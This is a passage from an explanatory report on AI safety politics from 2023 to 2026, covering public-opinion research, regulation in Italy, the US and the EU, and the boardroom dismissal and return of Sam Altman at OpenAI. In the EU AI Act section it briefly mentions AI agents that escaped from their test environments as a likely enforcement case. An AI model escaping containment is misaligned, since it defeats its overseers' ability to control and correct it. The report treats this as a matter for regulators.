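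Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

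The headlines about existential risk raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

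This is good evidence that a reader can hold both worries at once. But the critics were mostly complaining about legislators, funders and newspapers, which have a fixed number of hearings, grants and pages. An experiment on readers cannot settle whether those run short. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the same complaint in September 2026, when militaries were already using AI systems to kill people (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

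### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Other critics thought that the companies were warning of disaster out of self-interest. The columnist Brian Merchant argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone like Altman, because a product that could end the world would seem impressive. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote the rules.

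That October, Andrew Ng, who taught Altman at Stanford and helped found Google's AI research team, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to bring in strict rules because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning models that anyone can download and adapt (Business Insider). He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, but supported what he considered thoughtful regulation (SiliconANGLE (2023)). If Ng is right, these companies are using safety concerns to get rid of competition, whereas the usual worry is that competition makes companies careless about safety.

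The most thorough reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that people with nothing to sell are as worried as the executives. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Several employees also gave up large sums to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

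Alexander also showed that some of the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled years later that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This recollection is weaker evidence than a document from 2017 would be, but it describes more clearly than most public evidence how an executive responded to a safety proposal with competitive concerns.

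Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that the fear is invented, but it does not show that the companies' proposals are free of self-interest. A sincere executive can still prefer the rule that hurts rivals most, and will probably find it easy to believe in. It is therefore useful to examine which companies a given rule would burden most. A costly licence for every developer would fall hardest on newcomers, while a compulsory wait between frontier models would hurt the leaders most.

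### What the public and the experts said

When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, it claimed public support, citing a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. It did not name the poll, but the figure matches a Reuters/Ipsos online survey of 4,415 US adults from May 9 to 15, 2023. From July 31 to August 6 that year, the Pew Research Center asked 11,201 US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. 52% were more concerned, up from 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch, and only 10% were more excited. According to a review in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, other surveys point the same way, although many people choose the middle answer when one is offered.

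In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same of protecting American workers (Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About half rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

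None of these questions mentions competition between companies, so the polls cannot show whether the public blames it. An answer of "too fast" can reflect several different concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which pre-deployment testing would not prevent.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about competition directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 specialists in 37 countries on 24 risks, conducted between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers over several rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic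 harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). The estimate fell to about 7% if everyone made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", one of the largest drops for any risk.

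The survey's high ratings tend to obscure a flaw in using it as evidence that racing lowers safety. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as rapid development for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the definition already assumes that competition leads to unsafe products. Experts could rate how bad the result would be, but they could not dispute that link. The category also combines companies and states, which may need different remedies.

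The exact percentages are also open to doubt, because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk. They may be more worried than other AI experts, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also asked every expert, whatever their field, to choose their top three concerns. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices, which included disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%).

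### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy acted first. On March 31, 2023, three days after the pause letter came out, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The Garante saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It also objected that the company did not check users' ages and that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. Eleven days before the order, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

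In April the Garante set conditions for restoring the service. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use and correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users' ages. OpenAI met enough of these conditions for the service to resume on April 28. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

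The order concerned privacy and did nothing about loss of control and little about disinformation, but it is still the clearest case in 2023 of a government forcing a company to change a chatbot. Within four weeks, a regulator that could block OpenAI from a national market got the company to make several changes it had not made before launch. The regulator needed no new law because European data protection rules already applied.

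### The Senate hearing, the FTC and the White House

American officials relied more on voluntary cooperation. On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw licences from companies that broke safety rules. The senators were friendly, and several liked the idea, but the hearing imposed no obligations and Congress did not create the agency.

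In July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. According to a demand for documents published by The Washington Post, the commission wanted to know whether the company had mishandled personal data or harmed people through false statements about them. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model. The answers could have helped show whether OpenAI had rushed the launch of ChatGPT, but the commission published no findings over the next two years.

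On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The signatories made eight promises:

- to test their systems before release, inside the company and with outside experts, for dangers that included misuse, effects on society and threats to national security
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
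- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- to make it easy for outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- to develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when sound or images are AI-generated
- to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and where using them is inappropriate
- to give priority to research on the risks to society
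- to use AI on large problems such as disease and climate change

The promise of testing bears most directly on a race to the bottom, since the main rivals all made it together. But the text has no minimum length or standard for a test, no inspector and no penalty, and a company that suspected a rival of cutting corners could do nothing about it. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on sale. They therefore left ChatGPT and Bard as they were. (How well the companies kept their word is a matter for a later section.)

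In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A federal agency that Biden set up to test models was kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ABC News, it still evaluates some of the large companies' models, which they submit voluntarily.

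### The Bletchley Declaration and the EU AI Act

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems with controlling them as one possible source. They were particularly concerned that such models might amplify disinformation. They also agreed that the developers of these models had an especially strong responsibility for testing them.

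The declaration created no duties and no body to enforce them, but it led to further summits and to the International AI Safety Report, a regular expert review that Bengio chairs. The American and Chinese governments also both signed its description of the danger. Companies that fear being overtaken by China might have been expected to welcome that agreement.

Of these responses, only the EU's AI Act legally requires safety testing of the most capable models. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

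Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, an amount that only well-funded developers can afford. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. The code is optional, and Meta refused to sign it, but developers who don't follow it must still meet the duties.

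For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's first serious use of its powers may concern AI agents that escaped from their test environments, a case discussed in a later section.

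The heavier duties apply to all the largest developers, so a cautious developer should fall less far behind its rivals, at least in Europe. Whether this works in practice depends on how thorough a test the Commission requires, and after four months of enforcement it is too early to tell.

### The position in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading companies were asking for more than critics of the pause letter had thought they would ever accept. Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's call, the United States had no new law and no real enforcement.

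On November 30, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, leaders of several AI companies again called for safety rules. Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

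David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large firms were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. Ng made the same argument in 2023. It is strong against rules that apply to every developer, but much weaker against rules like the EU's heavier duties, which start at a size that few companies reach. Exempting small models also has a drawback, because some safety advocates worry most about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

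The companies also had more ordinary reasons to look responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and they began their campaign weeks before the midterm elections. Shoker thought they were more comfortable talking about extinction than about data centres, surveillance or hacking incidents. Even so, a company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to ask for a law that let the government block its products.

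Trump's position shifted slightly during the autumn. He came to accept that AI had risks to manage but still rejected binding rules, and his reason throughout was a race between countries. In September he dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX" that would help China. On October 4 he announced an AI task force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

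AI also became a campaign issue in the November 2026 midterms. According to the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These concerns are closer to Theusch's than to Hinton's. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and the industry's groups did badly. It considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, although a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

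## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the board of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said they could not rely on what Altman told them, and three of the four who voted against him have since repeated this under oath. After a year of fears about AI, it looked to many people as though cautious directors had tried to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast.

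### The five days

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent and owned no shares in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the independent directors voted Altman out, and he learned of the decision on a video call a few minutes before it took effect.

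In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the directors, and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also left.

Microsoft, which had received little notice of the dismissal, joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return. Altman worked on his comeback from his house in San Francisco with helpers including Chris Lehane, a communications consultant who later became OpenAI's head of policy. On Sunday, November 19, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch.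 The directors also approached Anthropic about a possible merger, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. More than 500 people signed at first, and eventually 745 of about 770 did. Sutskever signed it and wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on Friday and rose to a record high on Monday.

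By November 22 Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

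Although 97% of the staff signed the letter, it is poor evidence of what they thought about Altman's record on safety or about selling products quickly, because some had other reasons to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told a jury in 2026 that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of shares to investors that valued the company at $86 billion.

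### A story of safety against commerce

The board never published an example of what Altman had concealed, and even the people it put in charge wanted a better explanation. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

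Reporters had to rely on anonymous insiders. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that the dismissal was "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", one keen on rapid commercialisation and the other afraid that AI might destroy humanity. The New York Times reported that Sutskever had grown alarmed about the technology and thought Altman was paying too little attention to its possible harms. Goudarzi (2023) quoted both articles in *A tale of two camps*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but noted that the cause was still unclear.

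This version was partly true. Altman had written to staff about rival "tribes" in the company as early as 2019, and ChatGPT's success had widened the split. Sutskever had objected to Altman's attempts to raise billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for an AI chip business. But colleagues can disagree about safety for years without dismissing one another, and insiders did not identify in their reports a launch that the board had wanted to stop.

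The fear of a race made the gap easy to overlook. For eight months, readers had heard that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race", and Altman had signed the statement about extinction in May. Eleven days before his dismissal, he announced tools for making custom chatbots and GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's best model. The board had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Less than two months before the dismissal, a Platformer writer had asked Toner at a conference whether she would ever use the board's power to halt the company's work on human-level AI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. When the board suddenly removed Altman, people who saw it as a safeguard against dangerous AI assumed that it had found a danger.

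On November 22 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The letter was supposedly one of several grievances behind the dismissal. It concerned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. This would have been a notable result at the time, because language models were bad at arithmetic and a program that reasons reliably about numbers might learn to reason about other things.

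But Reuters had not seen the letter, and a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received one. Toner did not mention Q* when she listed the board's reasons under oath. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so a letter that arrived shortly before the vote could not have given him the idea. Q* is the least supported of the explanations. It probably spread so widely because people already feared a secret breakthrough and a company too eager to stop.

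### The accounts by date

Over the next two and a half years, participants and reporters gave many more explanations. Three reporters had unusually good access: Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that Altman had agreed to.

| Date | Who gave the account | Reason for the dismissal |
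|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | The board, in its announcement | Altman was "not consistently candid" |
| November 18, 2023 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, in a memo to staff | A breakdown in communication; no malfeasance, and nothing to do with safety practices |
| November 18–20, 2023 | Unnamed insiders, in the press | A struggle between commerce and caution |
| November 20, 2023 | Emmett Shear, interim chief executive | Not a specific disagreement about safety |
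| November 22, 2023 | Unnamed sources, in Reuters | A warning about Q*, among other grievances |
| March 2024 | WilmerHale, in a summary published by OpenAI | A loss of trust; not safety, pace or finances |
| May 2024 | Helen Toner, on a podcast | Altman withheld information and sometimes lied, including about safety processes |
| 2025 | Keach Hagey | Several deceptions, some about safety approvals for GPT-4 |
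| October 2025 and May 2026 | Ilya Sutskever, under oath | Lying, and setting executives against one another |
| April 2026 | Farrow and Marantz, from a dossier of about 70 pages | A pattern of lying, particularly about safety |
| May 2026 | Toner and Tasha McCauley, under oath | Dishonesty, resistance to oversight and bad management |

The people who ruled out safety as the reason for the dismissal in the first few days were not in a good position to know. Lightcap was not on the board, needed to calm customers and staff, and was soon pushing for the directors to leave. Shear had held his job for only a few hours when he wrote his denial, and he was still asking for evidence afterwards, so he must have been repeating what the directors had told him. Still, the directors had chosen him, and he had no obvious reason to protect Altman. He also said that he would not have taken the job without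 the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The directors are unlikely to have given that support if they had just dismissed Altman for being too commercial.

WilmerHale's investigation is stronger evidence, because its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, they found that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, "the pace of development", the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.

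According to the summary, WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the board had a choice. People often quote this phrase as if it cleared him, but in the same sentence WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed him. The lawyers also concluded that the November 17 announcement accurately described the board's reasons. The summary leaves open whether Altman had in fact been candid.

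WilmerHale conducted the investigation for a committee of the new board, which had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Farrow and Marantz reported that the firm produced no written report, which surprised many employees. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Outsiders therefore have only a few paragraphs of conclusions and cannot check the evidence behind them.

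### What Altman told the board about safety checks

In May 2024 Toner became the first director to explain the decision in detail. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He had also more than once given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, she said, so the board could not know how well those processes worked.

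Hagey's reporting gives examples. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board, a committee of employees that reviewed new models before release. In the winter of 2022, as the directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4, Altman told them that the committee had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the committee's approval, months before the model's public launch. Altman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors learned about it when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor afterwards. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also counts the Indian release among the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

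Murati described a third incident in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety committee. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers contend that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that OpenAI released it without a safety review. Her answer supports only part of this, because OpenAI could still have reviewed the model even if Altman falsely told her that it didn't have to.

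But Murati also testified that her problem with Altman was about "Sam creating chaos," not about safety, according to a Business Insider extract reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She complained that he told different people different things and had trouble making big, controversial decisions. The two parts of her testimony are consistent if she was objecting to his habit of misleading colleagues, which included misleading them about a safety review.

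The same distinction can reconcile Toner's account with WilmerHale's. The directors thought they could not tell whether any particular model was dangerous or OpenAI was developing too fast, because they considered Altman, who reported to them, unreliable. They may not have believed that either was true. It was therefore fair for WilmerHale to call this a loss of trust and for Toner to say that much of that trust concerned safety.

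Toner's sworn testimony also suggests that the safety checks were modest. She called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that developers combine things to see what happens and have no clear-cut test for safety. She said the safety committee's methods improved, becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time (both remarks are from Lopatto's (2026) live account of the trial). These weaknesses would be a problem at any developer, with or without rivals.

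If Hagey's account is right, the Indian trial is the best evidence in the dispute that someone gave users access to an AI model without a required check. But no one has shown that a rival's plans were the reason. Microsoft executives' own statements show that the company was in a hurry with OpenAI's technology that autumn. Competition is a plausible explanation, and so is carelessness about a new and unfamiliar committee.

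### The case for taking the directors at their word

The later testimony mostly supports what the board announced in 2023. Toner said the board dismissed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", resistance to oversight, complaints from two senior executives, and "his manipulation of board processes". In a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

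Two former directors said that the board was not told about ChatGPT's launch beforehand. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being informed about things. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's.

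OpenAI had a partial excuse for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its release. Staff expected a small research preview based on an older model, and a chief executive does not normally consult the board about every small release. The directors complained that they had not been told, which does not mean they would have stopped the launch. But they learned of it on Twitter, too late to delay it. Even if Altman meant nothing by the omission, it left him free to respond to competitors without oversight from the board, whose job was to restrain him.

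Sutskever gave the harshest account. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His document was 52 pages long. Farrow and Marantz described a dossier of about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs that Sutskever and others had compiled, so they may have counted additional papers. They reported that it contained allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety.

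The number of witnesses makes the case look a little stronger than it is. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirms that he put screenshots, most of which he got from Murati, into his memo, and admits that he relied on secondhand knowledge for some of his accusations. So Sutskever, Murati and the directors who read the memo are partly repeating one another when they describe the same pattern. But Toner's discoveries about the GPT-4 approvals and the startup fund do not depend on the memo. In court, Altman said he was not aware of what the four witnesses had said about his honesty but did not agree with it (The Mendocino Voice).

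Judging by the reasons the directors have given, they would probably have kept Altman if he had released the same products on the same dates but told the board everything. They might have argued with him about a launch and perhaps delayed one, but they would not have needed to replace him to find out what was happening.

The directors' fear of AI helps to explain why they acted on their complaint about Altman, though it was not the source of the complaint. Directors of many companies tolerate chief executives who shade the truth as long as the business does well, and OpenAI's was doing exceptionally well. These directors were less tolerant because they thought the product might become dangerous. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Some directors read the dossier as proof that a man with so much influence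 over humanity's future could not be trusted with it, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

### Toner's paper on signals

One document connects the dispute directly with the fear of a race. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Most of it is about governments. The three researchers asked how a state or a company can convince others that it means what it says about AI, given that anyone can make a promise. Their answer was a costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. They described four kinds:

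- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for instance by building test facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with a promise of continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front but can be recovered later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

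One of the paper's case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) with GPT-4, and researchers had received it well. But Toner and her colleagues thought it did little to convince the wider world that OpenAI cared about safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. They called the rush that followed at rival companies, including Google's "green lane", strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

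Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something comparable. The paper treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and credits the company with avoiding "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

Toner, a serving director of OpenAI, had thus publicly blamed ChatGPT for setting off a race. Her accusation concerned what ChatGPT had led rivals to do, and it left open whether OpenAI had tested ChatGPT properly. She did not use any inside knowledge. She and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had "presumably" not felt the need for detailed safety tests because GPT-3.5 was already in circulation. It is a little alarming that a director was making a guess that an ordinary newspaper reader could have made.

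Altman was angry about the paper. In an email seen by The New York Times and quoted by Futurism, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and didn't feel they were "on the same page on the damage of all this". The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work.

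His complaint was partly reasonable. Regulators would notice if a director criticised her own company, and she could have raised her objections in a board meeting first. But her duty was to OpenAI's mission, and the Charter warned of such a race, so she was doing her job by saying that she thought a launch had helped to start one.

The board cared more about Altman's alleged response to Toner's paper about racing than about the paper itself. Toner said in 2024 that he began lying to other directors to get her removed. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, but McCauley had not said that. The directors compared what he had told each of them and came to see his handling of the dispute as another example of the conduct they already suspected.

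Toner has since said that the press greatly exaggerated the paper's importance, and that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman when he began his campaign against her. Sutskever's year of preparation supports her account. The plan to remove Altman did not begin with the paper, but the paper shows that at least one director shared the fears of 2023 and was willing to apply them to OpenAI.

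### The struggle for control of the board

A third explanation is that each side was trying to remove the other. On the day Altman returned, Willison (2023) reproduced a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that the paper was a pretext for expelling Toner. In Gwern's account, expelling her would give Altman a temporary majority, which he could use to appoint friendly directors who would keep him in control permanently.

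The board's small size made such a plan possible. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 (Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd), and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. With Sutskever's support, Altman and Brockman had three of the six votes, and without Toner they would have had three of five. But by October Sutskever was secretly helping the other side, so Altman would have lost the vote he was apparently preparing for unless Sutskever changed his mind.

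Sutskever changed his mind three days after the dismissal. If he had wavered a week earlier, the board would have been tied, so the other directors had good reason to hurry. This explains some of the haste that WilmerHale criticised. Toner gave a similar reason for the secrecy, saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had known. The board's makeup also explains the date better than either safety or honesty does. Sutskever testified that he had waited for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman, and the departures of 2023 created one.

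Sutskever also had personal reasons for opposing Altman, who reduced his role in October 2023. Murati felt that Altman was undermining her role. Resentment could have made both of them quicker to believe that Altman was deceitful.

But a struggle for power does not fully explain the dismissal. Murati had just been given Altman's job, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and worked for his return. The independent directors had no shares and sought no posts for themselves, and two of them lost their seats. Someone who wanted to control OpenAI would also have had little reason to offer it to Anthropic. Nor did Toner act like someone trying to run the business. When executives warned that the company might collapse, she replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever's deposition.

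Her answer and the approach to Anthropic are the strongest signs that concern for safety affected the board's conduct. They fit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project more closely than anything else OpenAI has done. But both came after the dismissal, when the directors were looking for a way to end the crisis, so they are better evidence of what some directors would accept than of why the board dismissed Altman.

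### How a rival's offer decided the outcome

Competition had a clearer effect on Altman's return than on his dismissal. Investors could not vote the directors out, but Microsoft gained leverage over them by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees. The employees who signed the letter wrote that Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and the directors risked being left to govern a company with almost no staff.

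The threat worked because another company with plenty of money and computing power wanted the same people. Fortune (2026) reported text messages from the trial in which Altman asked Murati during the crisis whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If OpenAI's researchers had had nowhere else to continue their work, the board could probably have waited for people to calm down, explained itself and found a permanent successor.

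A board that wanted to hold back a dangerous model could face the same problem, because engineers who disagreed could leave and build it elsewhere. The same problem weakens Toner's remark about letting OpenAI collapse. OpenAI's work would have continued, because most of the people doing it were ready to move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have supervised them. Campbell saw this when she signed the letter. Competition can therefore weaken a safeguard even when nobody shortens a test and the people who try to use the safeguard are mainly concerned with something else.

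The new board had more experience in business and less in AI safety. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new members, one of whom had led the Gates Foundation, another had been Sony's top lawyer, and the third had run the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline addressed a problem the old board had faced, since its members had learned about the Indian trial of GPT-4 only because an employee happened to catch one of them in a corridor.

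## Musk v. Altman and the charge of putting profit before safety

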